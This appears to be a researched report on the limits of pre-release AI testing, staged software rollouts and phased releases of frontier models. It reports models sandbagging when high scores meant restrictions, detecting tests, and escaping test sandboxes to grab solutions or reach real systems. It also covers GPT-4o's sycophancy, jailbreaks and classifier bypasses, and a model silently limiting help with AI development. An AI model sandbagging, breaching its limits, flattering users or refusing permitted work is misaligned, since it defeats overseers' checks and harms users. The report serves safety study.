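Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They attribute part of it to poor tests. Many benchmarks, for example, use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut without having the skill being tested. But better benchmarks would not close the gap, because harm also depends on who uses the system and how, and testers can't foresee every use.

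Red teaming adapts to the system better than a fixed benchmark does, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it too can miss important kinds of risk.

According to the review, reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer who relied on such a score would underestimate what the model could do. The experiments were artificial, and the review covers only evidence published before December 2025.

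### Models that recognize tests

The best measurement from 2026 is by Williams and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's real traffic. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning during the tasks for statements that it was being tested and reasoning about how someone would check its work.

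| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning considers how someone will check its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Its reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The models usually recognized the tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can work out when prompted, so the answers probably overstate how often it notices a test on its own. Its written reasoning probably understates how often it notices, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

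*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. The real conversations came from public collections and from several companies' models, which made the comparison less clear. In one experiment, which model had written a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed.

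Neither study measured how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test, but there is some evidence that it does change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to weaken its response to being tested, and the model's answers became more like those in real use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

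A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer hints to misbehave cut measured sabotage almost to zero. Because the researchers made both changes, realism may explain only part of the drop, but some alarming test results may still be caused by the test conditions.

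Building tests from real conversations makes them harder for a model to recognize. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Some tests may remain easy to recognize however carefully people build them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't give to models yet, so a model that gets such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

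### What one study covered

No test covers everything, so readers need to know what a particular test left out. The UK AI Security Institute's study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., September 2026), is unusually clear about what it left out. The researchers gave the model difficult hacking exercises with a list of permitted targets, then watched whether it would attack software projects that weren't on the list as a route to its goal.

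The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios likely to provoke this behaviour. In each one, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated everything outside GPT-6 Astra, so no real system was at risk. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, without the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the most serious stage, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, in 0%. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early tests, GPT-6 Astra reached that stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

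These rates show that a clear instruction reduces the behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. They don't predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because the scenarios were meant to provoke it and the filters were off.

Souly and colleagues tested a limited number of scenarios and one narrow kind of misbehaviour, and say they are "very unlikely" to have found every relevant kind. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so the true rates may be higher. However, the model sometimes justified an attack by arguing that its surroundings were simulated. It sometimes misread the evidence, and once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters. The researchers think this suspicion may explain part of the increase over earlier models, but they can't tell how much.

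### Limits on outside testers

Bengio and colleagues note that commercial pressure limits the time for testing, since a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Tests also improve after their first results come out. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra includes results the Institute got from an early version of its test, before the researchers made the simulation much more realistic.

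Testing agents takes a lot of computing. With 100 scenarios, five runs of each and up to 200 turns per run, the Institute's test could take up to 100,000 turns per model. A second large model, usually Claude Opus 5, had to simulate the agent's surroundings throughout. Tests will need more computing as agents take on longer tasks. Outsiders also can't afford to build their own copy of a leading model to study. According to Bengio and colleagues, the cost of training one has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

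Outsiders often can't see a model's full reasoning or its real conversations, but they can still learn something about how it behaves. Using only public conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly forecast about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

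In September 2026, outside testers risked losing access to new models before release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Three days later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the Institute until US authorities had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. If one government's review must finish before another's can start, the second group of testers has less time unless the release is delayed.

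The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can therefore once again share models with the Institute before release, though neither the White House nor the companies had commented when the story appeared. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported in November that the US government's own testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which leaves outsiders unable to check its findings.

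### Incidents during testing

A system can do harm as soon as it has access to something real, which can happen well before release. Tests of AI models can be especially risky, because testers switch off safeguards and set hard tasks to learn what the model can do. According to Williams and colleagues, testers face a dilemma because a simulation may be inaccurate, but a test on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

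On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), the models did this to get the solutions to the test OpenAI was running.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. It later disclosed a fourth incident. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the first three cases to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company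 running the tests with it.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other runs probably had no route to the internet, so the rate among runs that had one could be much higher. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until the July review. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

CyberScoop reported that the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the systems as live and continued. Claude Mythos 5 detected the signs but treated a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after identifying its target as real. That result is encouraging but a single case, and the Institute found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models.

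Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and blamed both the faulty set-up and the models' behaviour. In its September assessment, it judged that behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation.

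Correcting the network settings would not prevent every such incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers increasingly need isolation and monitoring as well as better-behaved models.

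### Use inside the company

Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. The research model in Anthropic's incidents was not intended for general release, so a safety check that applied only at release would not have covered it.

Internal use can expose a company's own code and data to a model's mistakes. Williams and colleagues therefore used their method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same kind of work. Such a forecast is useful as a safeguard only if it comes before employees start using the model, when the developer knows even less about it than at release.

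## Staged rollout and canary releases of software

A staged rollout often starts with a company trying a new version on its own employees. The company then releases it to successively larger groups of customers and checks the results after each stage. Because the inputs are real, these checks can find faults that no test environment reproduces, though they catch accidental failures much better than attacks.

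### How a canary release works

The first stage of public use is often a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect dangerous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers, gives the example of a small web service. The operators send 5% of the traffic to servers running the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old version (the control). They compare the two groups for a set time. If the results are similar, they move more traffic to the new version. If the canary does clearly worse, they return its users to the old version, which is called rolling back.

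In one example, the new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If a canary release sends it 5% of all requests, only 1% of the total fail. Operators who watched only the total might mistake that 1% for ordinary errors, so they have to count errors separately for the new and old versions.

Engineers also have to run both versions at the same time. If they replaced the old version on a Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, they would mostly measure the difference between a working day and a weekend. The canary should run during busy hours too, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

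Google advises operators to compare no more than about a dozen signals, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good signals for a web service, and better than processor use, which can rise without harming anyone. Meta's default checks, though, include processor and memory use along with crashes and errors. Most teams there never changed these defaults, according to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026), so the defaults largely determine what a rollout at Meta can detect.

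After the canary come larger groups, which Microsoft calls rings. Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* gives an example from one of its major teams:

| Ring | Users | What the ring is for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Microsoft's own staff | Finding most of the bugs that affect users |
| 1 | Customers who use a wide range of features | Areas the team doesn't test extensively |
| 2 | Public accounts, ideally free ones | Problems of scale |
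| 3 | Large internal accounts and European customers | Problems of scale inside the company, and international problems |
| 4 | Everyone else | Completing the rollout |

The team waits after each ring, usually for 24 hours, because some faults take hours to appear. At that pace, the last ring gets the new version after four days. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also keeps backup copies of customers' data in paired regions. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, a change reaches one region of a pair before the other, so a bad change should not hit both at once.

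Most of Google's incidents start with a change to a program or its settings, so checking changes as they are released addresses the main cause of failure. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This estimate did not come from an experiment.

### How many sessions a canary needs

Suppose a new version has a fault that affects one session in 10,000, and the canary handles 10,000 sessions a day. The chance that the fault appears at least once on the first day is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Over three days it is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%, consistent with the zero-failure bound. These figures are useful if operators can recognize the fault from a single case, such as a kind of crash that the old version never had.

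Ordinary errors usually make this harder. If 0.1% of sessions fail anyway, because of lost connections and similar trouble, the canary will have about 11 errors a day instead of 10. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about three. To tell the two versions apart, operators need roughly this many sessions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With error rates of 0.1% and 0.11%, n is about 1.6 million. A canary with 10,000 sessions a day would need more than five months to reach that number. The control group is normally much larger than the canary, which reduces the number of sessions the canary needs, but even an unlimited control group would only reduce it to about 860,000.

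Larger faults are far easier to detect. If the new version doubles the error rate to 0.2%, about 23,500 sessions in each group are enough, which takes two and a half days. If it fails on 20% of requests, a few dozen are enough. A canary therefore catches severe faults almost at once, but detecting slight ones requires enormous traffic.

The formula assumes that the fault affects sessions at random. Suppose instead that one user in 10,000 owns a rare phone on which the fault occurs in every session, and that the canary has the same 10,000 users every day. The chance of having seen the fault is then 63% after the first day and still 63% after a month. The operators have to add new users to raise that chance.

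Some faults develop slowly. A program with a memory leak fails to release memory it has finished with, and crashes once none is left. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) notes that the crash can take minutes on one device and hours on another. A canary that ends after half an hour will miss most of these crashes.

Operators want to look at the results early. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix who repeatedly ran statistical tests designed for a single use. Each extra look increases the chance of mistaking random variation for a fault. With ten evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. The paper develops tests that keep to the stated rate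 however often developers look. These tests also compare the whole spread of results instead of just the average, because the average time a film takes to start can stay the same while a few viewers wait far longer.

False alarms matter because engineers stop trusting a check that raises many of them. Some of Meta's checks ran on canaries too small to give a steady reading, and crossed their limits at random. Engineers can exclude such checks from the smallest stages. Meta also started a programme that measured how often each check was wrong and gave new services better defaults. In a year, the programme cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues acknowledge that loosening a check can make it miss real faults. Engineers can therefore replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it.

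Canary releases of machine-learning models are also difficult because someone has to establish the right answer to each case before anyone can count the errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calculates that when the old and new models answer the same 600 labelled cases, the smallest detectable difference in accuracy is between 1.7 and 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often only one of them is right. Detecting a one-point difference takes thousands of labelled cases.

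### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines and hospitals relied on.

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each machine. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither the staged release nor the choice of version applied to "Rapid Response Content", the files that set which suspicious behaviour the sensor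 looks for. CrowdStrike sent these files to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

The underlying fault was nearly five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a sensor version released in February, which introduced a type of content with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields. Testers missed the mismatch because their test files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

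One of the two new sets of settings that CrowdStrike released on 19 July included a specific pattern to match against the 21st value from the sensor. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks content before release, approved the settings because it was built on the mistaken assumption that the sensor supplied 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

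Four earlier releases of this type of content had worked on customers' machines since March, but they could not have exposed the fault because all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. The staged rollout of the sensor hadn't exposed it either, because the content that would trigger it did not exist yet.

Staging the new content would almost certainly have worked. Machines crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a common kind of message between programs, so even a short first stage would have revealed the problem. If that stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

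CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes, but machines that crashed every time they started couldn't stay online long enough to download the replacement. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and some encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

CrowdStrike added a check that the number of fields matches, a safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and tests with a real pattern in every field. It now releases this content in stages and lets customers decide when to receive it. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the sensor can also now recognize repeated crashes and put the machine into safe mode automatically. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*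 (2025).

Security companies have reason to release detection updates quickly, because customers are exposed to new attacks until they receive them. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (Weber, 2024) describes how Microsoft handles this for its own security product, which can receive several detection updates a day. That is too many for each to get the weeks of testing given to the product's monthly driver updates. Microsoft still releases detection updates in stages, but more quickly, and keeps them out of the kernel so that an error is unlikely to crash the machine.

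### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

A live trial can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model did well before release on most of the company's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who received it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

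The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often enjoy agreement and praise, so the fault could have improved these results. The update had also added users' thumb ratings to the model's training signals, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to earn good ratings. With the same measures, a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

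OpenAI began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout might have let it read complaints from an early group before everyone had the new version, although a small group would also have made fewer complaints.

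OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to stop a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before its release. Comments can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, although they are harder to count than ratings.

### Why a canary can miss attacks

Unlike CrowdStrike's faulty content, a vulnerability usually takes an attacker to trigger, and the users who receive a canary release may not include one. If only ten of a service's users are able and willing to attack the new version, a random 1% of users will include none of them about 90% of the time. Microsoft's ring 0 is probably even less likely to include an attacker, because it contains only employees.

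A canary release can be uneventful even if an attacker has found a flaw in it, because an attacker who receives the new version early has a good reason to wait. The flaw might give access to 1% of users today and to all of them next week. Using it today could also alert the developer, who could fix it while few people have the new version. The attacker's risk in waiting is that somebody else may report the flaw in the meantime.

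Even a successful attack on the canary may leave its measurements unchanged. Most of them count failures, but a break-in can consist entirely of requests that the server handles without error. For example, someone who reads other customers' records through a missing permission check gets fast, normal responses. Google notes that its model of canary risk considers only whether the service is available, not incidents such as data leaks. Meta's default checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors would probably also miss data theft that doesn't disrupt the service.

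Some attacks are easier to detect. Attempts to exploit a memory error often crash the program several times before one works, and copying a whole database creates unusual traffic. Developers can monitor for such attacks, for instance by measuring how much data each account downloads, but only if they have thought of the attack beforehand.

### Slow rollout of a security fix

When the new version fixes a vulnerability, a slow rollout leaves the remaining users exposed while attackers can compare the fixed program with the old one to work out the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (2008) discusses research on an automated version of this method, which had a reasonable chance of producing a working attack within seconds. At the time, Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the addresses it served, according to Dale Peterson's *Automatic Patch-Based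 Exploit Generation* (2008). Peterson noted that the technique covered only some kinds of vulnerability and that a tool for the others was still a long way off.

AI models are now much closer to being such a tool. Hive Security (2026) relays Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from recent Firefox and Windows patches in hours, under constrained laboratory conditions. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (April 2026) put the average time to exploit a vulnerability at under 20 hours. A fix that spent 24 hours in each of Microsoft's first four rings would reach most customers more than three days after those 20 hours had passed.

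Because staged rollouts delay fixes, companies make exceptions for urgent ones. Microsoft allows a fix for the most severe class of bug to go straight to the affected machines. It can also update all Azure regions at once to fix an extremely critical vulnerability, though it describes such exceptions as very rare. A fix that skips the stages can do the same kind of damage as CrowdStrike's update, so the developer has to weigh the chance of a bad fix against the chance of an attack during a staged rollout.

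*Defenses Against Automated Patch-Based Exploit Generation* (Bambenek, 2008) discusses a proposal to send out patches in encrypted form, over as long as necessary, and then release the key to everyone at once. Attackers could not study the patch while it spread, but customers could not run it either. A mistake in the patch would therefore affect all customers together when the key was released, with no chance to catch it in a small group first.

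The conflict is milder for software that runs only on the developer's own servers. Attackers can't download the old and new versions to compare them, so a staged fix reveals less.

### Damage and time

Staging still limits the damage an attacker can do. Someone who exploits a flaw during a 1% stage can reach only about 1% of users, provided the operators have isolated the canary from everything else. Often they have not, and Google points out that the canary and the control may share databases and networks. If a canary server can read every customer's records, an intruder who takes control of it can too, however little traffic the server handles. For a new version with a high risk of unknown flaws, restricting what the canary can reach may therefore matter more than keeping its share of traffic small.

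A staged rollout also gives outside researchers and the company's own red team time to attack the new version under real conditions while few people depend on it. The developer can then repair what they find before the next stage. This is a good reason to extend an early stage, but only if somebody spends the extra time looking for flaws, since another week of ordinary traffic adds little evidence about attacks.

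### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback does not undo what the new version has already done. It cannot recover stolen data, and an intruder who used a flaw to create an account or install a program on a server may keep that access after the old version returns. Some transactions are also hard or impossible to reverse. Google warns that even artificial test traffic can be dangerous on a billing system, because the system might start charging real customers. The company could refund those charges, but it could not recall an email or retrieve a secret sent to the wrong person. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

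Rolling back can reopen an old vulnerability. If a release contains both a security fix and an unrelated fault, returning to the earlier version removes the fix after attackers have had a chance to study it. Small releases reduce this problem because the developer can withdraw the faulty change and keep the fix.

Rollback also depends on the developer's control over the running copies. OpenAI could update the servers that ran its model, and CrowdStrike could send a replacement to any machine that stayed online. Apache could not update the copies of Log4j inside other companies' products. An AI developer loses control in the same way when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone can keep a copy. This is one reason to restrict access to a new model at first.

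## Phased releases of AI models in practice

AI companies stage their rollouts by giving a powerful model to chosen partners first and to the public later, often changing its safeguards in between. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did this in 2026, mainly because their models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Partners instead of a random sample

The first users in a random canary release resemble later users, so their error rate is a fair forecast for the rest. A developer can't make the same forecast from users it picked for their trustworthiness, because they may use the model differently from the public. A bank's security team asks a model for different things than students do, and some requests that will be common after the public release may never come up while only selected partners have access.

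A canary release limits damage by exposing only a few users to a fault, while a partner stage relies on the users having no wish to do harm. The developer can therefore give partners a more dangerous version than the public will get. Partners often receive a model with some filters switched off, because they would block legitimate security work. The developer then learns little from partners about how well those filters resist attack, and when it adds filters for the public release, the public gets a system that the partners never used.

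Phased release of AI models goes back to GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two recent graduates had published their own model of the same size in August, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

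### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so capable at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for defensive security work. They used it to find flaws in existing software, so the flaws could be fixed before attackers had an equally capable model. The programme tested that software far more than it tested the model, but it also showed Anthropic what the model could do when experts used it, which helps in deciding how strict a public version's filters need to be. In June, Anthropic moved the partners to a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic planned to widen access gradually.

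On 26 June, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to an even smaller group, about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, which had asked for the restriction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution. It judged that the model did not cross its highest risk threshold, but it couldn't foresee every risk, especially if people combined the model with other tools. Still, it objected to the government's role, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

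OpenAI did not name the 20 customers when it announced the restriction, so outsiders couldn't judge which uses the restricted stage would cover. It called this stage a temporary step towards wider access within weeks. FAR.AI included the model in its July comparison of jailbreak prices. OpenAI has since said that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a later model, the level above the "High" rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol.

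Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program, a limited programme for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). These members and Google's internal teams were to get a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google said that capabilities at this level required a phased release (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). It was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers.

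Google says the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical vulnerability that earlier leading models had missed, in software that hospitals use worldwide. Zorz notes that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the vulnerability. On 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, Google released the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. It also added hundreds of partners to Fairwind, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Thirteen days is long enough to fix a filter that obstructs partners' daily work, but it leaves testers little time to look for a new kind of attack.

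### Claude Fable 5 before its release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with some requests that looked like attempts to copy its abilities into another model. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model now largely because it had become more confident in these safeguards.

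Classifiers decided when to pass a request on, like the filters in Anthropic's earlier red-teaming programme. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only requests in that margin, well short of the dangerous ones.

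Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. In its launch statement, quoted by ITPro, the company says an outside bounty programme accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours. However, i-SCOOP reports that the UK institute made early progress towards one in a brief first period of testing.

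Testers in the bounty programme spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the zero-failure bound, this suggests that similar testers would need at least 330 hours on average to find one, which is a long time for one person but little for the public as a whole. Three days after release, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people used it and one in 100,000 of them spent an hour attacking it, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, twice as long as the bounty programme's testers.

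The testers' main result also covered only universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said at launch that narrower ones were probably unavoidable for any model, and a narrow one led to the model's withdrawal.

### The first three days

Because of the safety margin, the filters soon caught harmless questions too. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system routed the question to the weaker model. In a small test published by seconds0, a pseudonymous source, the filter blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, a subject with more dangerous uses. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anthropic reported that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both results can be right because most sessions don't involve biology.

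Users also objected that Fable 5, without telling them, limited its help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It then made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." A partner stage might well have missed this problem, since few security teams ask for help with that work.

Also within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company said Pliny had worn down the model's own tendency to refuse, which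 it said is possible with nearly every language model, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone bypassing the classifiers to get dangerous material.

Anthropic is right to distinguish between the model and its classifiers, because a separate classifier can block a dangerous answer even after a user has got past the model's refusal. But only Anthropic could check which model had produced each answer, and its own account is the only evidence for the review of recent use.

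### The Amazon report and the directive

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, found a more consequential bypass. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

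Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said it should lead AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

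Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that no leading developer could meet. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

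The officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, and ABC News reports that official concern had grown since that warning. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and described creating "a cyber weapon". Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. Someone who learns that a prompt gets past those filters can't tell at first whether it unlocks a few routine tasks or everything the model can do. If it unlocks a lot, each day of waiting gives attackers time to use it.

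Even so, the order was an odd response to that worry. A working jailbreak would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order covered only foreign nationals. It cut off all users only because Anthropic couldn't tell which ones were foreign nationals.

### Comparison with weaker models

Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given the Amazon researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the answers in Amazon's report.

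The company ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the result has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks that other public models didn't also present, and told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. ABC News reports that a broad group of cybersecurity experts criticized the action.

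The published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same technique would do on software with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique didn't expose the ability to find such flaws. To confirm this, an outside tester would have to try the technique on harder targets and see whether the filters blocked it.

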